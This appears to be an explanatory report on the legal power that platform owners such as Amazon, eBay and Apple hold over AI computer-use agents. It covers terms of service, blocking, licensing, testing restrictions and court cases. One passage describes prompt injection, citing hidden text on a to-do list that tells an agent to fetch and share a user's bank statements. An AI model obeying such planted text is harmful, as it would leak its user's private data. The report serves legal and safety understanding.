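# Platform owners' legal power over which AI agents may operate their software

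## What is a computer-use agent, and whose permission does it need?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface made for people. It reads a screen or web page, then clicks, scrolls and types. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have released such agents, and people use them to compare prices, book appointments, fill in forms and update accounts.

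The agents usually work on websites, apps and operating systems that belong to somebody else. The company that controls such software, such as Amazon for its shop or Google for Android, is the platform owner. Most owners built their software for human visitors, and many now want a say over which agents may use it. The law gives them several ways to enforce their choice, but in a few places it takes that choice away. The result affects which agents the public can use and who can check whether those agents are safe.

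### How the agent works

A language model cannot press a key. It takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs a second program, the harness, to carry out what it asks for. Model and harness work in a loop:

1. The user sets a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model.
3. The model returns an action, for instance a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down.
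4. The harness performs the click.
5. The harness captures the screen again and sends the new image back. The cycle repeats until the model asks for nothing more.

The cat and the coordinates come from *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. Claude can choose among 17 actions there, from taking a screenshot to holding down a key, and it often returns several at once. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click would land in the wrong place. The model never connects to the computer directly. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. It also describes a variant in which the model writes short scripts that read and operate the page's underlying code, which can be faster than working from screenshots.

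The parts of this loop can run on different machines. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, works in the tabs of the user's own browser and takes screenshots of them for the model. Perplexity's Comet browser also runs on the user's computer, while models on Perplexity's servers choose the actions, according to a court brief filed in support of Perplexity by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, with its own cookies and logins, and keeps working after the user switches off their phone. Smaller developers can rent remote browsers from specialist companies. The whole loop can also run on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* announcement describes a version of a small computer-use model that people can install and run on certain Windows 11 PCs.

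Where an agent's browser runs can affect whether a website lets it in. An agent in the user's own browser reaches the website from the user's own connection, perhaps with the user already logged in, while a cloud browser connects from a data centre. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page, warns that a website may block the cloud browser even if the same site works normally in the user's own. The location also matters in court, because computer-misuse law depends on who accessed whose computer, and the parties to Amazon's lawsuit over Comet disagree about that.

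### Who is involved, and what they do

Four parties have a stake in whether an agent may operate a piece of software. The user is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows. The agent developer builds and supplies the agent, often on top of another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The platform owner controls the software that the agent operates. The outside tester does independent evaluations and is someone neither company controls, such as an academic, auditor or journalist. Staufer and colleagues point out that browser agents work in environments whose owners may have no relationship with the developer and no way to negotiate terms with it.

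Deploying an agent means using it for real work, with real orders and real money. Testing means measuring how well and how safely it does that work. One common test, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks across 136 popular websites. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's newer family of small agents, gives a success rate of 72.3% on this test for the largest of them. A safety test might check whether the agent stops to ask before it makes a payment. In red-teaming, the tester tries to make the agent fail or cause harm.

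The most worrying attack on these agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text in content the agent will read and the agent follows that text instead of its user. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of an innocent-looking to-do list containing invisible text that instructs the agent to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. The attack is possible because the agent's loop feeds the page's contents and the user's wishes to the same model, which can mistake one for the other.

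Anthropic puts the success rate of such attacks on its current configuration below 0.08%. That figure comes from the company's own tests, which used attack techniques already known to work, and Anthropic warns that new attacks may fall outside those tests. Outside testers could help here, but there is little public evidence that they are doing so. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues could document third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so they may have missed some unpublished testing.

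### How owners keep agents out, and when they must let them in

An owner that wants to exclude an agent has four main instruments:

- Contract. The terms of service that a customer accepts, or the end-user licence for installed software, can forbid automated use.
- Technical blocking. The owner's systems try to recognise automated visitors and turn them away, for example by network address or with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.
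- Copyright and anti-circumvention law. Copyright restricts the copying of programs and pages, while anti-circumvention law, chiefly section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids getting past technical measures that protect copyrighted works.
- Computer-misuse law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes access to a computer without authorization, which roughly means permission, and lets owners sue.

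Interoperability duties, by contrast, legally oblige a platform to give other companies' products working access to its features. The leading example is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places duties on the largest platforms, called "gatekeepers". An EU decision of July 2026 under the DMA deals with rival AI assistants on Android. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic study of who should control agents' use of accounts, note that interoperability rules typically concern standardised connections between systems. Whether an agent may click through the pages of a customer's account is a separate question.

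### When the user says yes and the owner says no

A woman with an account at an online grocer might tell her agent to repeat last week's order, replace anything out of stock with the cheapest equivalent, and pay with her saved card. She is allowed to do all of this herself, and she has given the agent permission to do it for her. But the grocer hasn't given the agent permission. Its terms may forbid automated access, or its security system may block the agent's browser.

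Her permission covers her account and her money, but it does not obviously cover the grocer's servers. The agents' developers do not settle this for her. Anthropic makes users responsible for respecting websites' terms, "including any restrictions on automated access", and OpenAI tells users that each website ultimately decides whether to admit OpenAI's cloud browser.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that the grocer ordinarily should not be able to refuse the agent. On their view, someone entitled to use a service should be able to delegate that use to an agent, much as she may choose her own browser. Services can already stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, but Pattison, Boulos and colleagues distinguish the two cases because a human borrower gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas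 an AI agent was never going to be a customer. This distinction holds for the agent itself but is less convincing for the company that sells it, which may be competing with the grocer for the same shopper.

Zhang and Xu are more sympathetic to owners, because automated use can add load, weaken the signals that owners use to detect fraud, expose other people's data and bypass advertising. But a ban on it can also protect an incumbent's business from a useful rival. It also discourages investment in agents, because the owner can shut one out after its developer has spent money adapting it to the site. Zhang and Xu use their model to support a middle course, in which agents that pass a certification get protected access and the owner can refuse the rest.

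Both papers propose new rules. Pattison and colleagues, who focus on the United States, complain that current laws and terms give platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents.

### Why an agent is not simply a scraper

Much of the existing law and practice on automated access developed around scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk, for example to build a price database or train an AI model. A scraper collects information for whoever runs it and usually needs no customer. The grocery agent, by contrast, carries out one customer's errand inside her account.

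Zhang and Xu define the difference through four conditions on what they call a delegation right, most of which a scraper would fail. The customer must be able to revoke the agent's authority. The account must remain hers, with the agent acting as her representative. The agent can do only what she could do by hand. And the right covers only how she uses the account, so it gives the agent's developer no claim of its own to the grocer's data or systems.

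Cloudflare, which provides security for many websites, already separates bots that their operator controls directly from bots that end users can control, in its page *Bot Information for Google-Agent*. Google makes a similar distinction for robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Google's programs that fetch pages at a user's request, including the agents on its servers, generally ignore that file.

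In practice, the distinction between agents and scrapers is not always clear. Pattison and colleagues concede that an agent asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages, and platforms have told them that a single request can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. An agent could also gather training data for its developer while running the user's errand. The paper treats that as a breach of the agent's authority, but a platform owner would have trouble detecting it from the traffic. Owners often cannot tell that the visitor is an agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic. A grocer that wanted to admit its customers' agents but block scrapers would have struggled to do so.

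### Why a tester often needs two permissions

The outside tester is in a weaker position than the woman ordering groceries, because a tester running hundreds of tasks isn't trying to buy groceries. That makes it much harder to argue that the agent merely does what a customer is entitled to do.

The tester first needs an agent, and the agent's developer sets conditions on its use. OpenAI, for example, tells people who build on its computer-use tool to follow its usage policy and business terms. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company's conditions may matter as well. The tester also needs somewhere to run the agent, and if that is a live website, the platform owner's permission becomes relevant too.

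An agent's developer and the company whose website the agent uses can each give permission only on their own behalf. Even if a developer invites the public to attack its agent, a tester still needs a grocer's permission to plant a hostile message on one of the grocer's product pages. The grocer's consent doesn't prevent the developer from closing the tester's account.

An owner may also treat shopping and testing differently. Versions of the grocery-delivery company Instacart's terms, captured in 2026 by the archiving service ConductAtlas, did not ban agents outright, but customers who connected an outside automated system did so at their own risk. The terms also barred anyone without Instacart's authorisation from using the service to "test, or improve" an AI system. On a plain reading, a customer could use an agent to fill a basket, but someone who had the agent do so to measure its performance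 would be in breach without that authorisation.

A tester can sometimes do without one of the permissions. Awadallah and colleagues released the Fara-1.5 models for download under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, so a tester can run them without an account that the developer could suspend. A tester can also avoid using the owner's live service by working in a replica environment, a purpose-built imitation of a website.

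When Microsoft's researchers generated training data on live websites, they stopped their agent from registering accounts, completing purchases or sending messages, partly because such actions would "create legal exposure". To teach it those steps, they built six replica services, including an email system and a marketplace, whose databases they could inspect and reset after each attempt. A replica lets a tester watch an agent complete a purchase, but it lacks the real shop's defences and the text strangers have written on its pages unless somebody adds them.

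## What do owners' terms and technical rules say about AI agents?

Some platform owners ban AI agents outright, some allow agents that identify themselves, and some charge for access. A few also restrict testing or the publication of test results. Many of these rules began as clauses about scrapers or office software, and owners later added a few words about AI. A court would not necessarily enforce them.

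### Bans on automated access

eBay has one of the plainest bans. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compared the old and new wording of its user agreement. The old version already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access without eBay's express permission. The new version, which took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026, keeps that sentence and adds examples: "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. (LLM stands for large language model.)

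The change was smaller than it looked, because an agent that shopped on eBay without permission in 2025 was already breaking the rules. The ban applies to automated access "for any purpose", and placing orders without human review is only one example in its list. On that wording, an agent that fills a basket and waits for the customer to press the button still needs eBay's permission. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes the ban too narrowly, as covering agents that place orders without such review, which would leave room for one that stops and asks its user first.

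eBay revised the agreement again from 28 June 2026. Morton (2026), in *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026*, describes new terms on livestreams, shipping and arbitration, and mentions no change to the clause on agents.

eBay's enforcement came later than the wording in its user agreement. Muse, an agent that Meta released in September 2026, could still browse eBay that autumn. Apetrei recounts how one user had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices and shipping details, until the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. When The Verge, a technology news site, then tried its own searches, Muse sometimes sent it to websites that mirrored eBay's listings, and access still seemed inconsistent on 12 November. eBay's spokesperson declined to say whether the company had introduced new limits, and described its approach to third parties as selective. Developers can learn from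 the user agreement that they need permission, but not how eBay decides who gets it.

LinkedIn's November 2025 user agreement forbids members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods to add contacts or send messages. A member whose agent answers her messages fairly clearly breaches this rule. Since August 2023, the New York Times's terms have prohibited people from scraping its articles with automated tools, or using them to train AI, without written permission. A subscriber whose agent opens one article and summarises it for her isn't training a model, and it is debatable whether she is scraping.

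Pattison and colleagues list several other common platform clauses, including bans on sharing login details. Such a ban could apply to an agent even if the terms never mention AI, because some users give their agents a password. The paper also describes a threat from Nikita Bier, a product executive at the social network X, to ban any user who experimented with OpenClaw-style automated access. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. The ban would directly affect the user but not the agent's developer.

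Depop, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, will add restrictions on AI agents to its US terms on 1 January 2027 (Morton, 2026, *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*).

### Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves

Amazon does admit agents, at least on paper. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the terms that its shoppers accept, define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for somebody else. An agent may use the shop if it meets several conditions:

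- Every request it sends must include the word "Agent" and the agent's name in the user-agent string, a line of text that normally gives a browser's name and version.
- It must not disguise itself as a person, for instance by imitating the speed of human typing or by completing a CAPTCHA.
- It must answer truthfully when a page asks whether it is human.
- It must not get round any measure that blocks or limits agents.
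- It must stay out if Amazon has asked it to.

Amazon last updated these conditions on 30 May 2025. A copy that ConductAtlas captured on 14 September 2026 still contained the identification requirement.

The last condition on the list gives Amazon a veto. The company also reserves the right, at its "sole discretion", to limit whether and how any agent uses its services. An agent that labels itself correctly therefore meets a requirement but gains no right to use those services. The label also makes the agent easier to refuse, since Amazon's systems need only look for one word. Developers who expect a refusal thus have a reason to omit the label, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants agents to be identifiable.

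These rules bind the customer as well as the developer, because they apply to anyone who uses an agent on Amazon or allows one there. The customer accepts them for her whole household. If her agent omits the label, she is in breach and Amazon can close her account, although she probably cannot change what the agent sends.

An older part of Amazon's *Conditions of Use* excludes from the customer's licence any use of robots and similar tools for gathering data, as well as any collection of product listings or prices. An agent that compares prices could comply with every rule on agents in the same document and still break this one. The document does not explain how the two parts fit together.

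Businesses that sell through Amazon have a separate contract. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced a new policy for sellers that requires agents to identify themselves as automated, comply with the policy at all times and stop accessing Amazon's services if Amazon requests it. The announcement covered "automated software" as well as AI agents, which worried sellers who had used ordinary programs for years. One asked about software that collects new orders and returns tracking numbers. Another asked whether the outside service they used to claim reimbursements from Amazon now counted as an agent. Both questions are reasonable because the definitions are broad.

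### How a website recognises an agent

Amazon's labelling rule depends on honesty, because any program can put any name in its user-agent string. Robots.txt, a format that dates from 1994, also depends on honesty. A website's owner uses the file to list which parts of the site are open or closed to a named program or to all programs. These rules work only if a program fetches the file and follows them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal specification in 2022 with a warning that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

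Another problem with using the format for agents is that an owner can close certain pages but has no standard way to set a condition such as "ask the customer before you pay". According to CX Network, a trade publication, eBay added a "Robot and Agent Policy" to its file in December 2025, written in ordinary English, that prohibits buy-for-me agents. It also closed its shopping-cart pages to every automated agent except Google's shopping bot.

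Owners have long backed up such requests by trying to detect automated visitors. Pattison and colleagues describe the signs that websites used to look for, such as a network address with a bad reputation or pages requested faster than a person could manage. These signs worked well for detecting scrapers. An agent that operates an ordinary browser for one customer shows fewer of them, so owners have more trouble telling the agent from the customer.

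Digital signatures offer a more reliable form of identification. One scheme, Web Bot Auth, has been under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force since 2025 and works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of linked keys, which are long strings of data. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature that covers details of the request, including the website's name and an expiry time.
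3. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the secret key could have produced a match.

The website can then identify the agent's developer, but not whether a customer authorised the visit or what the agent will do next. In October 2025, the payments company Visa introduced a related scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which a signed request can also indicate whether the agent is browsing or buying and help the shop recognise the customer.

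None of this obliges an owner to admit anyone. Signatures may also favour well-known companies, because a valid signature helps only if the owner trusts whoever holds the key. A university group that builds its own harness around a downloadable model could publish a key, but a shop would have no particular reason to trust it.

### How Amazon shut out Meta's Muse

Amazon enforced its rules in September 2026 by blocking Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf. Muse also checks email, manages calendars and books reservations. It had been available in the United States for only a couple of weeks but was already the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*.

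Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, Meta's AI agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". It added that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

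Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the shop, and that the agent did not identify itself while browsing. The second complaint is based directly on the *Conditions of Use*. Amazon also objected that Muse could read a customer's account pages and purchase history, and that it appeared to capture and store login details.

Meta had already addressed the point about login details when it launched Muse, saying that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. Deutscher adds that a second AI agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases. These measures protect the customer from mistakes by Muse, but they don't determine what Meta itself could see. Each customer's Muse runs in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers, and Deutscher reports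 that Meta could in theory still access the data inside. In September Meta was testing a version meant to make that impossible.

Amazon's spokesperson compared Meta's Muse to a food-delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is imperfect because customers usually order through an account with the delivery app, whereas Muse uses the customer's existing Amazon account. Amazon's stronger point is that Meta is a large business that stands to gain from Muse's visits and had not asked for permission.

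Amazon has commercial reasons too. It told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages. Agents could also bypass the advertisements, which bring Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that by late November the two companies had met several times to discuss a deal, mainly over advertising and how to handle search results. People familiar with the talks said Amazon was also worried about the quality of the results Muse would show and about its relationship with shoppers.

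This makes it unlikely that identification was the main obstacle. Meta could presumably label Muse's requests without months of negotiation. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that the company had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October, which gives Meta much more to bargain with than a small developer would have after the same refusal.

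### Licences and fees for non-human users

Companies that sell business software have argued for years about what automated use should cost. Licence fees often depend on how many people use a program, which leaves open whom to count when another program does the work.

The leading English case is *SAP v Diageo*, decided by the High Court in February 2017. Diageo, a drinks company, ran its business on SAP's software. Diageo paid by the number of "named users", meaning individuals permitted to use the software directly or indirectly. It then built two new systems on Salesforce's platform. Sales staff used one to manage their visits to bars and shops, and customers used the other to order drinks online. Neither group opened an SAP screen, but their actions caused the new systems to exchange messages with SAP's software, which held the prices and processed the orders.

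SAP demanded more than £54 million in additional fees. Diageo argued that it had already covered the traffic by paying for the SAP product that carried the messages. Mrs Justice O'Farrell found that the sales staff and the customers were using SAP's software indirectly, so Diageo owed further fees. She left the amount to be decided later.

The decision depended on the wording of one contract, and other licences define use differently. But it shows how a company might owe fees for an agent. If a company's customers ask an agent for stock levels and the agent looks them up in a program licensed per user, the program's owner may argue that each of those customers is a user. In 2018, SAP introduced another way to charge. Under its "digital access" model, a company pays for certain documents that outside systems create in SAP's software, such as sales orders, regardless of how many people or programs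 are involved.

Microsoft has a similar rule against what it calls multiplexing. A company cannot reduce the number of licences it needs by placing another program between its staff and Microsoft's software. If 500 employees send requests through one agent, the company may still need 500 licences.

Microsoft also charges for automation that runs by itself. Its Power Automate product can click through desktop programs by following a script. When an employee is signed in and supervising, the employee's own licence covers the work. When nobody is there, Microsoft calls the automation unattended and requires a separate licence for each bot, at a list price of $150 a month in 2025. A computer-use agent is harder to classify, because someone may set it a task and leave a few minutes later.

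Owners can also restrict application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels that programs use to exchange data without going through a screen. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, changed its API terms to forbid bulk export of messages and the use of its data to train language models. It also sharply limited how fast many outside commercial apps could read old conversations. Restrictions like these give developers a reason to build agents that read the screen instead, and the service's ordinary terms apply to those agents.

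### Phones and desktop operating systems

An agent that works across a whole device needs more than one owner's consent. The company that makes the operating system decides what any program may do on the device, and each app's owner can separately refuse the agent.

Apple's licence for macOS limits the number of virtual copies. Testers like virtual machines because they can start each trial from a clean copy. The licence for the 2024 version, Sequoia, let a Mac's owner run up to two additional copies of macOS on it in virtual machines, for a short list of purposes that included software development, testing during that development, and personal, non-commercial use. A laboratory that wanted 100 virtual Macs at once would therefore have needed 50 real ones. An outside researcher testing the safety of somebody else's agent might also have had trouble showing that the work was part of software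 development.

On the iPhone, Apple relies more on technical limits. The operating system keeps each app separate, so an assistant from the App Store cannot read another app's screen and press its buttons. It can use the actions the other app's developer offers through Apple's system. In November 2025, Apple also changed its App Store rules to require apps to disclose any sharing of personal data with another company's AI and get the user's permission for it. An agent that sends screenshots to a model on a remote server could easily fall under that rule.

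Android gives apps more scope. Its accessibility functions were built for tools such as screen readers, which help people with disabilities by reading out the contents of other apps and pressing buttons for them. An AI agent could use the same functions to operate the phone, but Google forbids apps in its Play store from using them to plan and carry out actions autonomously. This restriction matters more because Google's own assistant, Gemini, can use Android features that rivals can't. The EU decision of July 2026 concerns that difference in access.

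The Chinese company ByteDance avoided app-store limits by working with a phone manufacturer. On 1 December 2025 it released a preview of its assistant Doubao on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant was part of the phone's system software and had permission to read the screen and tap inside other companies' apps. A user could ask it to compare an item's price across several shops and place the order.

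Within days, people who used the assistant with WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, reported warnings and forced logouts. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security measures. ByteDance switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. Users also ran into restrictions in the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and several banking apps.

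On 5 December ByteDance itself announced that Doubao would stop operating banking and payment apps, and that it would restrict the assistant's use in some games and for collecting rewards that apps offer to real users. ZTE had given Doubao full access to the phone, and the phone's owner had asked it to act, but it still lost some of its most useful functions in less than a week because app owners objected.

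### Limits on testing and on publishing results

Rules written for other purposes may also prevent an experiment. Amazon's licence covers only "personal and non-commercial use" of its services, and an academic evaluation is hard to describe as personal. A safety researcher may also want to know whether an agent will complete a CAPTCHA, or claim to be human when asked. Amazon's rules for agents, in its *Conditions of Use*, forbid both, so the researcher can observe either behaviour there only by causing a breach. Amazon also bars reviews and other posts that are "injurious to third parties", which would probably cover a review containing a hidden prompt injection, even if a researcher planted it as a test.

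Other clauses allow the test but forbid the tester to publish the result. They are common in database licences and are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s DeWitt published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle then began forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results without permission. Some companies have since softened the rule. Amazon's cloud business lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include enough information for others to repeat the test and let Amazon test their own products in return.

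A DeWitt clause might not apply to a test of an agent. A researcher who reports that an agent completed 60% of its tasks in a database program is mainly measuring the agent. But if the researcher blames the failures on the program's slow speed or confusing menus, the report starts to look like a benchmark of the program as well. A cautious researcher might therefore leave out the details others would need to understand the failures.

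In the best-known legal challenge to such a clause, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, in 2002. The company had told customers that they could not publish reviews of its products or disclose benchmark results without its consent. It cited this restriction in 1999 when it demanded that the magazine *Network World* retract an unfavourable review of its firewall.

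The state court ruled against Network Associates in January 2003 and ordered it to stop using the language that restricted publishing reviews and benchmarks. The restriction appeared on the software's disks and download page among what the company called "rules and regulations", but not in the licence agreement, which claimed to contain all the terms. The court found that this could deceive customers into thinking the law forbade them to publish a review. It did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is invalid, so a company that puts one openly in its licence can still argue that the customer agreed to it.

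## What can an owner do when its terms are broken?

An owner can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms on its own authority, but it usually has to go to court for anything more. There it must prove that a contract exists and that the defendant agreed to it. If the agent's developer never agreed to a contract, the owner can try tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on one.

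### When a click or a visit makes a contract

American courts generally ask whether a website gave the visitor reasonably clear notice of its terms and whether the visitor did something to accept them. An ordinary purchase can meet both requirements, even if the customer never reads the terms. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, explains that a click on "I Agree" or "Purchase" may serve as an electronic signature for the accompanying terms as well as the sale.

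Terms that sit behind a link at the foot of the page are harder to enforce. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hold a customer to such terms because nothing on the site had prompted him to agree. The result is different when the user actually knows about the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), an appeals court in New York held a company to terms that it had seen every day and ignored. Owners send warning letters partly because a company that keeps using a website after receiving one can't easily claim it didn't know the terms.

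The woman ordering groceries almost certainly accepted the grocer's terms when she opened her account, so she had a contract before her agent did anything. Whether she has a contract is less clear if the agent opens an account for her at a shop she has never visited.

### When the agent does the clicking

Around 2000, American legislators wrote rules for contracts made by machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under California Civil Code's *Section 1633.14* (2023), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents could fit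 the definition and can probably commit their users to purchases.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*, an article on a software vendor's site, points out that Congress never defined what makes a machine's action attributable to someone.

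If the woman tells her agent to order from a particular shop, the agent's acceptance of the shop's terms should be easy to attribute to her. Attribution is less clear if she asks for the cheapest oat milk and the agent opens an account with an unknown seller, accepting a clause that sends all disputes to arbitration. If a prompt injection on the seller's page caused the agent to accept the clause, she would have a strong argument that the seller cannot hold her to it.

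These statutes stop people from escaping a contract merely because software clicked the button, but they don't make every clause enforceable. Arizona State Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*, that state's version of the model law, leaves the terms of the contract to the substantive law that applies to it. A court might still have to decide whether a notice that only the agent's model processed counts as notice to the user. If the terms ban agents, the agent's click would bind the user to the contract and put her in breach of it at the same moment.

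### How an owner can reach the agent's developer

Suing customers one at a time would be expensive and bad for business. The agent's developer is a better target, but it may have no contract with the owner.

Sometimes a developer has agreed to the owner's terms by using the website itself. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets automatically. A federal court in California found that RMG had probably breached Ticketmaster's terms by using the site. The law professor Eric Goldman cites the case in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), and wonders whether it suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some theory other than hacking.

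In *Southwest Airlines v. Kiwi.com* (2021), a Texas court ordered Kiwi, a travel agency, to stop selling Southwest's tickets without permission while the case went on. Southwest had written to Kiwi about its terms, and the court treated Kiwi's continued use of the airline's site as acceptance of them.

Both companies had dealt directly with the websites, whereas the developer of an agent that runs in a customer's own browser can argue that only the customer is using the shop. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument under the CFAA in August 2026, but it left tort claims open and expressly preserved Amazon's power to set terms "for its users".

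The owner can also sue the developer for inducing its customers to break their contracts. In California, the owner must prove five things:

- It had a valid contract with the customer.
- The developer knew about that contract.
- The developer acted intentionally to bring about a breach, or knew that one was substantially certain to follow.
- The customer did break the contract.
- The owner suffered a loss as a result.

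A warning letter helps with the second and third. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba sent Perplexity's chief executive a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), telling the company to stop "using, enabling, or deploying" Comet's agents in Amazon's shop. The word "enabling" helps Amazon because it covers a company that supplies the agent for customers to run.

The closest precedent is a dispute over Glider, a bot that MDY Industries sold to play *World of Warcraft* for its customers. Blizzard, the game's owner, banned bots in its terms and claimed that MDY had interfered with its contracts with players. A trial court ruled for Blizzard, but in 2010 the Ninth Circuit sent that claim back because the two sides still disputed facts relevant to whether MDY had acted improperly. An agent developer could make a better case than MDY did. Glider's only purpose was to play a game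 whose owner forbade bots, whereas a general shopping agent works on thousands of websites, many of which may not object.

Amazon's case against Perplexity may produce the first ruling on what a platform owner can do when an AI agent breaks its terms. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026, and the law firm Constantin reports that it relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, expects website owners to consider trespass and unfair-competition claims too. No court appears to have decided whether the developer of a general-purpose agent is liable for inducing its users to break a website's terms.

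### Closing accounts, damages and injunctions

Closing the account is the cheapest remedy and often the most effective. The owner loses one customer's business, but the customer may lose her order history, stored purchases or professional contacts.

Damages for breach of contract compensate the owner for what it lost, and one agent's visit may cost it almost nothing. The grocer made a sale, and its loss might be some server time and a few advertisements that nobody saw, both hard to value. An owner can avoid this problem by naming a sum in its terms. In 2024, for example, X set damages at $15,000 for every million posts that someone views within 24 hours, though one user's agent would be unlikely to view nearly that many. Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

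For most owners, the best remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop. A single injunction against a developer could shut out millions of users' agents at once, and a developer that disobeyed it would risk punishment for contempt of court. To get one, the owner normally has to show that money would not repair the harm, so the difficulty of pricing lost data or lost control may help its case.

### How hiQ lost to LinkedIn on the contract

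Owners often cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn* as proof that their terms are enforceable. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. On 23 May 2017, LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop. hiQ sued two weeks later, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ for a second time on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

LinkedIn then returned to its contract claim. In an October 2022 ruling, made public the next month, the trial judge, Edward Chen, concluded that LinkedIn's user agreement "unambiguously and enforceably" prohibits unauthorised scraping and fake accounts. As Proskauer (2022) describes, hiQ had breached the agreement through its own scraping and through contractors who logged in to LinkedIn on its behalf. But the judge mostly denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial.

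One reason was that LinkedIn might have waited too long. Its executives had attended hiQ's own conferences, where hiQ talked openly about scraping. According to Orrick (2022), the law firm that represented LinkedIn, the judge saw a genuine dispute over whether LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce the agreement. The same defence could help a developer if an owner has knowingly tolerated its agent for months. Many terms include a clause meant to defeat this defence, under which failing to enforce a rule does not waive it.

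The dispute never reached a jury. On 6 December 2022 the companies settled, and the judge approved their proposed judgment two days later. hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) contains the terms:

- hiQ owes LinkedIn $500,000, and neither side can claim any other money.
- hiQ may never again use automated means on LinkedIn without written permission, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not".
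- It may not use LinkedIn to develop a commercial service without written permission.
- It must delete the profiles it collected and the software it used to collect and analyse them.

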